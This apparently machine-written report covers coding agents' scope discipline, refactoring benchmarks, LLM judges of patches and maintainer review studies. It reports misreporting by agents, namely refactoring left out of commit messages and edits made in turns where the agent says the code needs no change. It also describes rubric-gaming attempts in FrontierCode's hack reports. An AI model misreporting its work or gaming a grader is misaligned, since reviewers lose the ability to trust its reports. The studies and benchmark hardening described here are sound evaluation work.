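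Fowler was writing for people who know their project and whose own time limits how much they refactor. An agent can rename 40 functions in the minute or two that Fowler allows for a small refactoring, but each rename adds to the reviewer's work. The agent is also less able to guess which code the team will come back to. Fowler's argument therefore applies to agents best in the case of preparatory refactoring, which benefits the task itself.

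### Keeping changes separate

A commit is tangled if it mixes unrelated or loosely related changes. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) examined five Java projects and found that up to 15% of bug fixes were tangled. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2016) put the share at 7% to 20%.

Herzig and Zeller were mainly concerned with the project's history. One way to find fault-prone files is to count the bug fixes that touched each one. If a fix in client.py also tidies up a settings file, the settings file's count goes up although nothing was wrong with it. They estimate that such tangled changes wrongly link at least 16.6% of source files to bug reports.

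The size of the problem depends on what counts as tangling. Four people labelled each changed line for *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, which estimates that only 17% to 32% of the changes in bug-fixing commits fix the bug itself, but that at least 66% of those in production code do. Many of the other changes must therefore be in files such as tests and documentation, which reviewers usually want to see alongside a fix.

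A team that works with agents has more practical reasons to keep refactoring separate. Suppose the retry in client.py overloads a struggling server, and the maintainers revert the commit. The revert also restores the old names of the four functions, which breaks any code written since then that uses `build_headers`.

Separating refactoring from behavior changes also makes mechanical checks more useful. A differential test can show whether a commit that only renames functions changed behavior. If the same commit adds a retry, the test will find differences even if the renames are correct, and somebody has to work out which edit caused each one.

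Much of the conflict with Fowler disappears if the agent cleans up immediately but puts the clean-up in its own commit. Some remains, because Fowler distrusts any practice that adds friction to small repairs, as a separate commit for each one does. But an extra commit takes an agent almost no effort, so an agent has less excuse than a person for mixing clean-up with other changes.

### Refactoring that the commit message leaves out

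In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 14,998 commits to Java code that developers made with coding agents in 1,613 projects. Using RefactoringMiner, which compares the code before and after a commit and recognises 103 types of refactoring, they found 51,412 instances. Of these, 18,801 (36.6%) were in commits whose messages didn't state an intention to refactor. The researchers read this as a sign of tangling, where agents tidy nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug.

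The true share is probably higher, because the test for a stated intention is loose. A message passes if it matches any of 87 patterns, including words that begin with "add", "fix" or "chang". The four renamings in the client.py patch would count as announced if the message were "Add retry for 503 responses", but not if it were "Retry on 503".

Horikawa and colleagues describe unannounced refactoring as sporadic, and most commits without announced refactoring do contain none. But the 18,801 unannounced instances they counted come from only 1,882 commits, an average of about ten per commit, compared with about eight in commits with announced refactoring. A few huge commits may account for much of this, but the average suggests more than an occasional renamed variable.

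The study has no human figure to compare with the 36.6%. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2009) found that programmers also frequently leave refactoring out of their commit messages and mix it with other changes, so agents may have picked up the habit from humans. Developers may also have asked for some of the unannounced refactoring in their prompts. About 89% of the commits came from a single product, OpenAI Codex.

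Still, the advice Horikawa and colleagues draw from this is easy to follow. Developers can tell agents in their standing instructions not to refactor outside the task, and require any clean-up to go in a separate commit or pull request.

### Ten requests to refactor further

Beck and Fowler point out that knowing how to refactor doesn't tell a programmer when to start or stop. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested whether agents stop when they should. They used 60 Java codebases: 50 textbook algorithms of 13 to 229 lines, and ten highly graded student programs of about 1,400 to 2,100 lines. A language model acting as the user asked the agent to refactor, then to refactor further, ten times in all. It was instructed not to say what to change, where or why. With five models, this gave 3,000 turns, and the agent left the code unchanged in 454 of them.

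The main measure is the churn before the agent first stops:

```
churn = lines changed before the first turn without an edit
        / lines in the original program
```

Lines changed include those the agent added, deleted or edited in place. Suppose the original program has 100 lines, and the agent changes 120 lines in the first turn, 90 in the second, 40 in the third and none in the fourth. The churn is 250/100 = 2.5, even if the agent changes more lines in later turns. If the agent changes lines in every turn, all ten turns count. The table shows the averages for the 50 algorithms.

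| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn before it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 3 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | close to 10 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | close to 10 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 |

These numbers are high partly because the programs are short, and an agent can easily change 30 lines several times over. On the student programs, churn ranged from 0.47 to 0.88.

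The models also resumed making changes after they stopped. Opus stopped earliest on the algorithms, but then changed another 6.7 times the original number of lines. According to static-analysis tools, most of the improvement in quality came in the first turn. After that, the classes became more dependent on one another without any matching gain. All five models split code into new functions far more often than they merged functions, and GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 classes or methods per program that it had added earlier.

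Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edit code in the same turn in which they say it needs no change. On the student programs, Opus made an edit in 71.7% of the turns in which it said this. This figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers used a keyword search to find the statements. They tuned the search against turns without an edit, so they can't separate its mistakes from real contradictions.

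The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on a binary-search program ten times at each of five reasoning-effort settings. It made substantial edits at every setting, and at the higher ones it more often removed or rebuilt its own work. One model on one program is too little evidence to conclude that more effort generally makes things worse.

The obvious objection is that the user asked for every one of these edits. Someone asking for more refactoring for the tenth time may be quite annoyed to be refused. Jiang and colleagues accept that their user is a worst case, which they call "semi-adversarial", but reply that the later edits didn't improve the code. This has some force, since a person who asks for refactoring wants better code, and an edit that improves nothing meets the request only literally. But the first-turn edits did improve the code, and the churn measure includes those too.

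A good answer to the fifth request would be to leave the code alone, say why, and ask what the user is trying to achieve. Agents asked for a concrete goal in 275 of the 454 turns without an edit. The study can't show how much an agent refactors when somebody asks only for a retry, which is the more common situation. It also included no check of whether the programs still worked after ten rounds.

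### Guessing which refactoring somebody wants

A vague request can also lead to the opposite problem. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, collected 100 large refactorings by developers in 87 open-source projects. On average, each one changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines. Agents attempted every refactoring separately from a detailed description of around 1,900 characters and from a hint of around 38 characters that named only an area of the code or a problem with it.

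Each task has about 81 rules on average. Some describe patterns that should be gone from the code, and others describe patterns that should have appeared. The score combines these with the project's tests:

```
alignment = share of rules satisfied, if the tests show no regression
            0, otherwise
```

A patch that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75%, or 0% if it breaks the tests. The best agent, running GPT-5.2, scored 69.6% with the detailed descriptions and 7.9% with the hints. Its score with the hints rose to 15.1% when it wrote a plan before editing, and to 20.6% when a second model, given information about what the developers had done, picked the closest match from several plans.

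The detailed descriptions also kept the agents on task. For the three strongest agents, 48% to 50% of the changed lines matched one of the rules, about the same as in the developers' own patches (48.5%).

The 7.9% understates the agents' ability, because many sensible refactorings would fit a 38-character hint and an agent gets credit only for resembling the one the developers chose. Nobody measured how a second developer would score. GPT-5.2 is also well behind today's models. But Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the patches and found failures that have little to do with taste. One agent focused on a typo in a class name and ignored the wider problem. Another added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. The agents tended to change too little unless they had to plan first.

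### The same bug in a sibling path

Changing too little can leave users with a fault that somebody thinks is fixed. Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 partly to catch this. Its "thoroughness" criteria cover unstated correctness conditions that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. In one example, the prompt describes a bug in one code path, and the agent must also find and fix the same bug in a sibling path, a parallel piece of code that does similar work.

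When the benchmark came out in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The tasks had also become larger, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the stricter criteria.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and the reviewers who prepared the tasks frequently found subtle edge cases that the original had missed. An agent that does more than the human developer did is therefore not necessarily overreaching.

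Suppose an issue reports that `fetch` crashes when the user's token is empty, and the line that causes the crash also appears in `upload`. An agent that fixes `upload` goes beyond the wording of the issue, as it did when it renamed `mk_headers`, but this time the reason for the request also applies to the extra change. One way to check whether an extra change is justified is to imagine the person who wrote the issue finding that code unchanged a week later. They would reopen the issue over a crash in `upload`, but hardly over the name `mk_headers`.

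The retry is a harder case. Retrying `upload` after a 503 could submit an order twice if the server saved the order just before it failed. The same fix may therefore be right for one function and harmful in the other, even though they look alike and both can get a 503.

An agent should therefore reproduce the fault in the sibling path and check that the same repair is safe there before applying it. If it can't do both, or if it isn't allowed to edit the sibling's file, it should mention the problem in the pull request and leave the sibling code unchanged. If the faulty line appears in 30 places, moving it into one shared function may be better, but the agent should ask before making such a large change.

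### Why a line limit errs in both directions

The simplest mechanical check here is a cap on changed lines. Suppose the maintainers of client.py set the cap at 40 lines. The table applies it to some of the changes above, assuming eight other lines call the four renamed functions.

| Change | Changed lines | Within the limit? | Would a maintainer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the default timeout | 2 | Yes | No |
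| Rename four functions | 24 | Yes | No |
| Paste the retry into three functions | 24 | Yes | Only if duplication is acceptable |
| Merge the three copies, then add the retry | 60 | No | Probably |

The cap accepts both unwanted changes and rejects the one that leaves the file in the best state. Choosing another number doesn't help much. A limit of 60 allows the merged function, but also more than twice as many renamings. A limit of 20 blocks the renamings, but also many bug fixes that come with a decent test. Refactorings of average size in CodeTaste would exceed either limit many times over, even though the developers wanted them.

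A cap also gives the agent a reason to do worse work. It can get under 40 lines by copying and pasting the retry code, leaving out the tests, or ignoring the bug in `upload`. A limit relative to the smallest good solution would be fairer, but whoever set it would have to know that solution already.

The number is more useful as a signal that the agent should explain or split the change. The 60-line patch can be split into two commits. The first only moves code, across 52 changed lines, so a differential test can check for any change in behaviour. The second contains the 8 lines of the retry, which a reviewer can read carefully.

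## Learned judges: how they grade a change and how often they err

A learned judge is a trained model, usually a large language model, that grades a change against a description of what somebody wants. It can take into account what the changed lines do, whereas a 40-line cap only limits their number and so rejects the patch that merges three copies of the sending code. Nobody has to turn the description into an exact rule, so a judge can cover norms such as "reuse the project's helpers" that lose part of their meaning when written as linter rules.

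A learned judge can misapply its own criteria, whereas a program that counts lines gets the count right. The judge can accept a change that violates a scope expectation (a missed violation) or reject an acceptable change (a false alarm).

### From request to verdict

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of such judges in software engineering and defined a judge by its inputs and outputs. It receives criteria, one or more items to grade and sometimes a reference solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, and may add an explanation and suggestions. For a code change, the procedure usually goes like this:

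1. Collect the request, the diff and any other parts of the repository that the judge needs, such as the callers of a changed function.
2. Add the criteria. These can be a single question or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria with weights.
3. Ask the model for a verdict on each criterion and a reason for it.
4. Optionally, repeat this with the same model or others, and combine the votes.
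5. Turn the verdicts into a decision or a score.

Judges differ most in what they receive at the start. A judge at Meta received the patch and 20 examples of good and bad patches. One at Google received a bug report, the patch and a rubric for that bug. Neither could search the repository, so neither would have detected that `backoff_delay` in client.py duplicates a function in another file, unless a rubric mentioned the duplication.

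The usual way to combine votes is by majority, as in SWE-Shield. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of breaches and raise false alarms on 10% of acceptable changes. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches about 90% of breaches and raises false alarms on about 3% of acceptable changes. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

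In practice, the benefit of combining judges varies a lot. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches by 35 agents for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and used the verdicts to estimate how much each of 20 new agent versions improved on its predecessor. A single judge's estimate differed from the test results by 3.8 percentage points on average. Taking a majority vote increased the error to 4.3 points, while averaging the judges' reported probabilities reduced it to 3.0.

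Voting worked better on a set of customer-service conversations, where four judges erred in opposite directions. One judge rated the weaker of two agents 17.8 points higher on retail tasks, when it was 9 points lower. Requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error on those tasks to half a point.

Asking one model several times reduces only its random errors. When Li had the three coding judges grade the same patches again, they repeated their earlier verdicts 88% to 92% of the time.

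### FrontierCode's rubrics

FrontierCode uses a judge only for what its other checks can't settle. Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of criteria:

| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it | Part played by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The change works | Runs hidden tests on the patched code | None, or adapts the tests to the agent's function names and wording |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code builds and passes the linter | Runs a command that must succeed | None |
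| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail | None |
| Scope | Applies limits on files and size, sometimes with a question about the edits | Answers the question |
| Code quality | Compares the diff with a written description | Gives a score, which must reach a threshold |

The scope criterion can list files that the agent may change, must not change or must delete. It can also limit the number of changed lines, the number of changed files and the net growth of the code. Limiting net growth works better in the earlier example than capping changed lines, because merging the three copies makes the file 12 lines shorter and pasting the retry makes it 24 lines longer. But this limit misses the renamings and the new timeout, which add no lines. A semantic check is meant for such cases, with a model judging whether the edits stay within a certain part of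 a file, such as one function.

These limits suit a benchmark, where whoever writes the task already knows a good solution.

#### Scoring the patch to client.py

Each criterion has a weight, and some are blockers. The score is a weighted aggregate, which in its simplest form is:

```
score = 0                              if the patch fails any blocker
        weight passed / total weight   otherwise
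```

The table shows how the original patch to client.py and a revised version score on an invented rubric. The revision keeps the retry and `backoff_delay` but drops the new timeout, the renamings and the `except Exception`.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after a 503 (hidden test) | Yes | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests and linter succeed (command) | Yes | 1 | Pass | Pass |
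| Changes only client.py, by at most 50 lines (scope) | Yes | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Edits only `fetch` and what the retry needs (semantic check) | Yes | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Failed requests still raise an exception (hidden test) | Yes | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Uses the project's `backoff`, or explains why not (judge) | No | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Is easy to read (judge) | No | 1 | Pass | Pass |

The original patch earns 7 of the 15 points but scores 0 because it fails two blockers. The revised patch scores 12/15, or 80%.

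Blockers reflect how maintainers work, since good variable names don't make up for a broken error path. They also magnify the judge's errors. If the model wrongly judged that the retry didn't need `import time`, the revised patch's score would drop from 80% to 0. With five blockers that each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a flawless patch would score 0 about 23% of the time. This is a good reason to use tests for blockers wherever possible, and Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything a program can check reliably.

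#### Attempts to game the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author writes a "hack report". The author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to make sure the rubric accepts it.

For client.py, a lazy programmer might import `backoff` and never call it. If the judge accepted this as using the function, the author could reword the criterion to require the pause between retries to come from `backoff`. A rubric would be too rigid if it rejected a valid alternative, such as calling `backoff` and capping the delay.

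The author also has to write four solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%. These test whether the rubric can rank patches that all work, since a judge that is good at spotting terrible code may still be unable to tell decent code from excellent code. Other reviewers, including a Cognition researcher, then check the task and often send it back.

#### Scores in June and now

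Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the current version, 2.0, in results that Cognition published in October 2026. The closest models were GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Grok 4.7 (28.6%).

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led Cognition's results on the first version, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5 and the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Models have clearly improved since then, but the difference between the June and October scores doesn't measure how much, because the tasks are different and version 2.0 has 43% more blockers.

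A model can score 45.5% by clearing every blocker in half of its runs and earning 91% of the available weight in those runs, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the score is an average over five runs, that Cognition reports the pass rate separately, and that version 1.1 also gives a zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet. Some zeros may therefore have nothing to do with code quality.

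#### The 81% figure

Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. These claims differ because their definition of misclassification includes both wrong solutions that the benchmark accepts (false positives) and correct solutions that it rejects.

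Suppose the older benchmark makes 100 false positives and 100 false negatives. Removing 81% of the false positives leaves 119 errors, and removing 81% of all errors leaves 38. Either would be an improvement, but on a weak baseline. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The 81% figure also covers the whole benchmark, including its tests, so it is weak evidence of how often the judge is right about style or scope.

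### Two judges checked against engineers

Google and Meta have both compared a judge's verdicts with those of engineers. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses bugs found by Google's sanitizers, which detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. For each bug, a language model drafted a rubric from the bug report and the accepted fix, one developer edited it, and a second checked the edits. A judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled each patch valid or invalid and gave a reason.

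An agent produced 1,000 patches for 50 bugs, and 504 of them passed the test that reproduced the bug. The judge rejected 219 of these, or 43.5%. About 61% of the rejections were mainly for breaking a specific requirement in the rubric, such as a rule on memory management, and 27% were mainly for hiding the symptom without fixing the cause.

Some rejections were wrong. In five cases, the judge claimed the code wouldn't compile, although it had compiled and passed the test. The rubrics had told it to look for extra dependencies that those patches didn't need.

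To measure the judge's accuracy, three of the researchers labelled a sample of 115 passing patches and discussed any disagreements. They found 71 invalid and 44 valid. The judge accepted 22 of the invalid patches (31%) and rejected 3 of the valid ones (7%). If its error rates were the same across all 504 passing patches, about 60% of them were invalid, more than the 43.5% it rejected.

The judge was much better on clear cases. It missed 8 of the 46 invalid patches on which the three people had agreed from the start, and 14 of the 25 on which they had first disagreed. The labels for those 25 are also less certain, so a different group of engineers might have sided with the judge on some of the 14.

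The rubric made a large difference. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| What the judge used | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by developers | 22 | 3 |
| Unedited draft of the rubric | 19 | 15 |
| The accepted fix, without a rubric | 29 | 7 |

Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a good fix didn't have to meet. This prevented most of the false alarms but didn't help the judge catch more invalid patches.

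Human raters also agree more when they share rubrics. In a preliminary study, three raters who each wrote their own rubrics reached a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three new raters with a common set of rubrics reached 0.66.

Meta's judge shows how a reassuring figure can hide a weak filter. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, used a fairly small model to screen an agent's patches before engineers saw them. On 244 patches that engineers had labelled, it had a precision of 87%, meaning that 87% of the patches it rejected were indeed unacceptable. (The published table has its two rows swapped, but the counts in the text make this clear.)

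| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 57 acceptable patches | 46 | 11 |
| 187 unacceptable patches | 115 | 72 |

But 77% of all the patches were unacceptable, so random rejections would have been right 77% of the time. The judge missed 115 of the 187 unacceptable patches and rejected 11 acceptable ones. Of the patches it let through, 29% were acceptable, compared with 23% before screening.

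Maddila and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid wasting reviewers' time, and removing 72 bad patches does save some. Their model was also much weaker than today's and had no rubric specific to each bug.

### When the agent changes and the judge doesn't

Li shows why it is risky for a team to test its judge once and then keep using it as new agents come out. The three coding judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) received the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and judged whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared their answers with the benchmark's test results.

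For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini each accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-5 mini rejected 13% of the passing patches, Gemini 10% and GPT-6 Sol 22%. Even with GPT-6 Sol, the false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents.

Judges also accepted failed patches more readily when they came from more capable agents. Li compared failed patches for the same issues, to control for difficulty, and found an average rank correlation of 0.82 between an agent's success rate and how readily the judges accepted its failures. The same pattern appeared in a later test with eight versions of another agent program. One plausible explanation is that a stronger agent's failures look more like good code.

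This can create progress that isn't there. Suppose an old and a new agent both solve half of their tasks, and a judge accepts 90% of the good patches from either. It accepts 40% of the old agent's bad patches and 60% of the new one's:

```
old agent: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% accepted
new agent: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% accepted
```

In one of Li's comparisons, between two setups of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues solved fell by 0.4 percentage points when graded by the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points when graded by two of the judges.

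It may seem that the team could correct for this by measuring the judge's error rates on the old agent's patches. The standard correction is:

```
estimated success = (share accepted − false acceptance rate)
                    / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

new agent, with the old rates: (75% − 40%) / (90% − 40%) = 70%
```

The real figure is 50%, so the correction has doubled the error from 10 points to 20. Li found the same effect in the real data. Correcting with the old version's rates made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

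Li recommends labelling a fresh sample of both agents' work instead. Adding the judge's verdicts to such a sample of 80 tasks narrowed the margin of uncertainty by only about 5%.

The tests that Li used as the standard are imperfect. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and training leakage in that benchmark. When a separate model reviewed 175 of the supposed false acceptances, its verdict differed from the test result in 23% of them. But this rate was no higher for stronger agents, so bad tests probably don't explain the trend.

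Li studied whether patches work, not whether they stay in scope. An able agent's unrequested edits may also look more reasonable than a weak agent's, but nobody seems to have measured this. Li did test whether an agent's own account of its work misleads the judge, a concern that applies to scope as well. Adding the agent's closing message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

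### A thousand changes

How useful a judge's warnings are depends heavily on how common breaches are. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 10% of them break one of the project's norms. A judge catches 80% of the breaches and raises false alarms on 10% of the acceptable changes:

```
breaches:           100 × 80% =  80 caught, 20 missed
acceptable changes: 900 × 10% =  90 false alarms
warnings:            80 + 90  = 170
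share correct:       80 / 170 =  47%
```

The judge handles 89% of all changes correctly, but more than half of its warnings are wrong. If only 1% of the changes were in breach, it would give 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones. If 40% were in breach, 84% of its warnings would be correct.

The next table applies the same calculation to the measured error rates. The results are only a rough guide, because these judges graded whether bug fixes were good enough, not whether changes followed a project's norms.

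| Judge | Breaches caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Share of warnings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Google, with edited rubrics | 69 | 61 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol in Li's study | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Meta | 39 | 174 | 18% |

With figures like these, a warning is a reason to review a change, but not to reject it. The judge in the invented example still narrows the search, because a person who reads the 170 flagged changes finds 80 breaches, whereas 170 changes chosen at random would contain about 17. Only 2.4% of the 830 changes that the judge accepts are in breach, but a team that stopped reading them would miss those 20 breaches.

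### What a verdict costs

Model calls are cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the request, diff, rubric and a few relevant files come to 20,000 tokens and the answer to 1,000, a call costs 20 cents. Grading three criteria separately with three votes each takes nine calls, or $1.80 per change. A judge that explores the repository would cost more, with 500,000 tokens of reading coming to $4.

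Having people check the warnings is likely to cost more than running the judge, even if the judge votes nine times on each change. Nine calls for each of the 1,000 changes would cost $1,800. If each warning takes ten minutes to check, the 170 warnings above take about 28 hours, and more than half of that time goes on false alarms.

Good rubrics are the most time-consuming part. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including the prompt, tests, reference solution and rubric. The 150 tasks in the first version therefore took over 6,000 hours. A benchmark can spread this work over many runs because it tests every new model on the same tasks. If 300 runs use a task, 40 hours comes to eight minutes per run. A maintainer who wants one retry in client.py will use the rubric once, and could write the retry many times over in 40 hours.

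Google's approach is more realistic for everyday work, because developers edit a draft instead of starting from nothing. The median draft needed changes amounting to 14% of its length. But the model was given the accepted fix when it wrote each draft, and a new task doesn't have one yet. Shi and colleagues also haven't measured how much time the editing takes compared with reviewing the patches.

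### Which norms a judge can grade from the repository

A judge without a custom rubric has only the request, the diff and whatever it can find in the repository. That is often enough to grade style and reuse if the judge can search the repository for existing helpers and their callers. FrontierCode avoids the need for this search in tasks like the one about `LOG_WARNING()` because the maintainer has already written down which use of the function counts. None of the three accuracy studies tested a judge that could find such a helper for itself.

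For defaults and error handling, a judge can often spot unrequested changes from the issue and the diff alone. If the issue is "retry when the server returns 503" and the diff also changes the timeout to 30 seconds, the judge can flag the timeout as unrequested. With access to the repository, it could add that 35 callers rely on the old value. It still couldn't determine whether the maintainers would welcome the change, but a warning that the change is unrequested and affects 35 callers is useful even so.

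It is hard to judge whether a refactoring is proportionate because people disagree about how much extra change to tolerate, even though nearly all the evidence is in the request and the diff. In Google's study, unnecessary changes accounted for 9 of the 34 patches on which the raters first disagreed and 9 of the judge's 25 errors, cases that more access to the repository wouldn't have settled.

Shi and colleagues suggest a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. This might make verdicts more consistent, although the developers who edited the rubrics had deleted blanket requirements such as "changes must be minimal". The rule would also need a careful definition of "unnecessary". Otherwise, a judge might reject an agent's patch for fixing the same bug in `upload`, which FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria would reward.

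Design intent is the hardest norm for a judge to grade from the repository alone. SWE-Shield's judge worked from constraints that people had already matched to each issue, and developers still agreed with only 81% of its verdicts. Without those constraints, a judge has to infer the reasons for a design from code and comments, which leave some of them out. At Meta, an engineer objected to one of the agent's patches because it would have removed a flag "that's actually in use" in a running program. The patch looked fine in the code and fixed the failing test, so a judge would have needed to know what was running in production to catch the mistake.

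## Human review: what maintainers catch, miss and disagree about

The engineer at Meta who knew the flag was in use had information that wasn't in the diff or the rest of the repository. Experienced reviewers often have such information. A maintainer of client.py, for example, may remember that visitors leave after 10 seconds, or know that a colleague is about to replace the whole file.

Reviewers can also investigate beyond the diff. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes a startup where an engineer found that a test in an agent's pull request failed in three of five runs, although the automated checks had passed. A colleague said review mattered when reviewers compared a change with something outside the diff, such as boundary values, and added little when they only read the diff.

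People can therefore enforce norms that a program or a learned judge couldn't check from the repository. Whether they do depends on what they know about the code and how much time they have.

### What reviewers look for and what they find

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched 17 developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Of the programmers, 44% said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, and 39% said it was to improve the code. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code.

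Two of the smaller counts relate to scope. Reviewers asked authors to remove unnecessary or unused code in 55 comments and objected to wrong exception handling in 3. These counts don't show how many faults of either kind reviewers missed. The sample includes only discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out comments that authors acted on without replying, probably including many about style.

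The main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Most of the programmers (91%) said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback. People who knew the code found subtle defects and suggested better approaches, while others tended to comment on naming and style. In client.py, any reviewer could ask why the agent renamed `mk_headers`, but a reviewer would have to know the callers to see how a 30-second timeout affects a web page.

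### METR's merge study

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' verdicts with test results in a study published in March 2026. The study used four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from, though they may have recognised some.

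The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in an ordinary review. The main analysis counts patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. This seems fair, because when the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the agents' results for strictness:

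```
adjusted rate = share of agent patches accepted / share of human patches accepted
```

For example, if maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches and 68% of the human patches, the agent's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the agents' adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below their score on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

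```
solved according to the tests:           58%
accepted by a maintainer:                23%
accepted, after adjustment:   23 / 68 =  34%
```

Maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed the tests (23/58), or 59% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as maintainers being unwilling to merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of passing patches that deserved merging would be (40 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 52%, instead of 59%. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 human patches. METR's published margins leave this error out. With it included, the 59% could range from about 49% to 73%.

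#### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Low quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards, so it would cover many failures to follow the project's style or reuse its existing code. But some of the patches that passed the tests didn't work, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how often agents overstep.

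Patches failed for different reasons as models improved. Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its unacceptable patches passed the tests and failed only on quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

#### The study's limits

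METR doesn't claim the gap shows that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, which human contributors normally get. The maintainers also didn't have continuous integration, the automatic run of tests and linters on each pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to ignore missing tests.

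No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference is statistically weak and shrinks when only the best model of each period is counted. Today's agents may well do better, but we can't estimate by how much from this study.

### What the rejected third says about labels

Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Reviewers may differ in their judgments, and a different maintainer would have accepted many of these patches. Or standards may have risen since then, in which case today's maintainers might all reject the same third.

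The study can't separate these explanations, because it compares one maintainer's verdict on each patch with the project's earlier decision. Where a project had two maintainers, METR divided the patches between them. If each maintainer had a 68% chance of accepting any human patch, independently of the others, two maintainers would agree on only 56% of the patches (0.68² + 0.32²). If maintainers rejected patches only because standards had risen, the two could agree on every patch.

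Most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there. A yes-or-no label hides this, since a patch that needs a better variable name gets the same "reject" as one that breaks the project.

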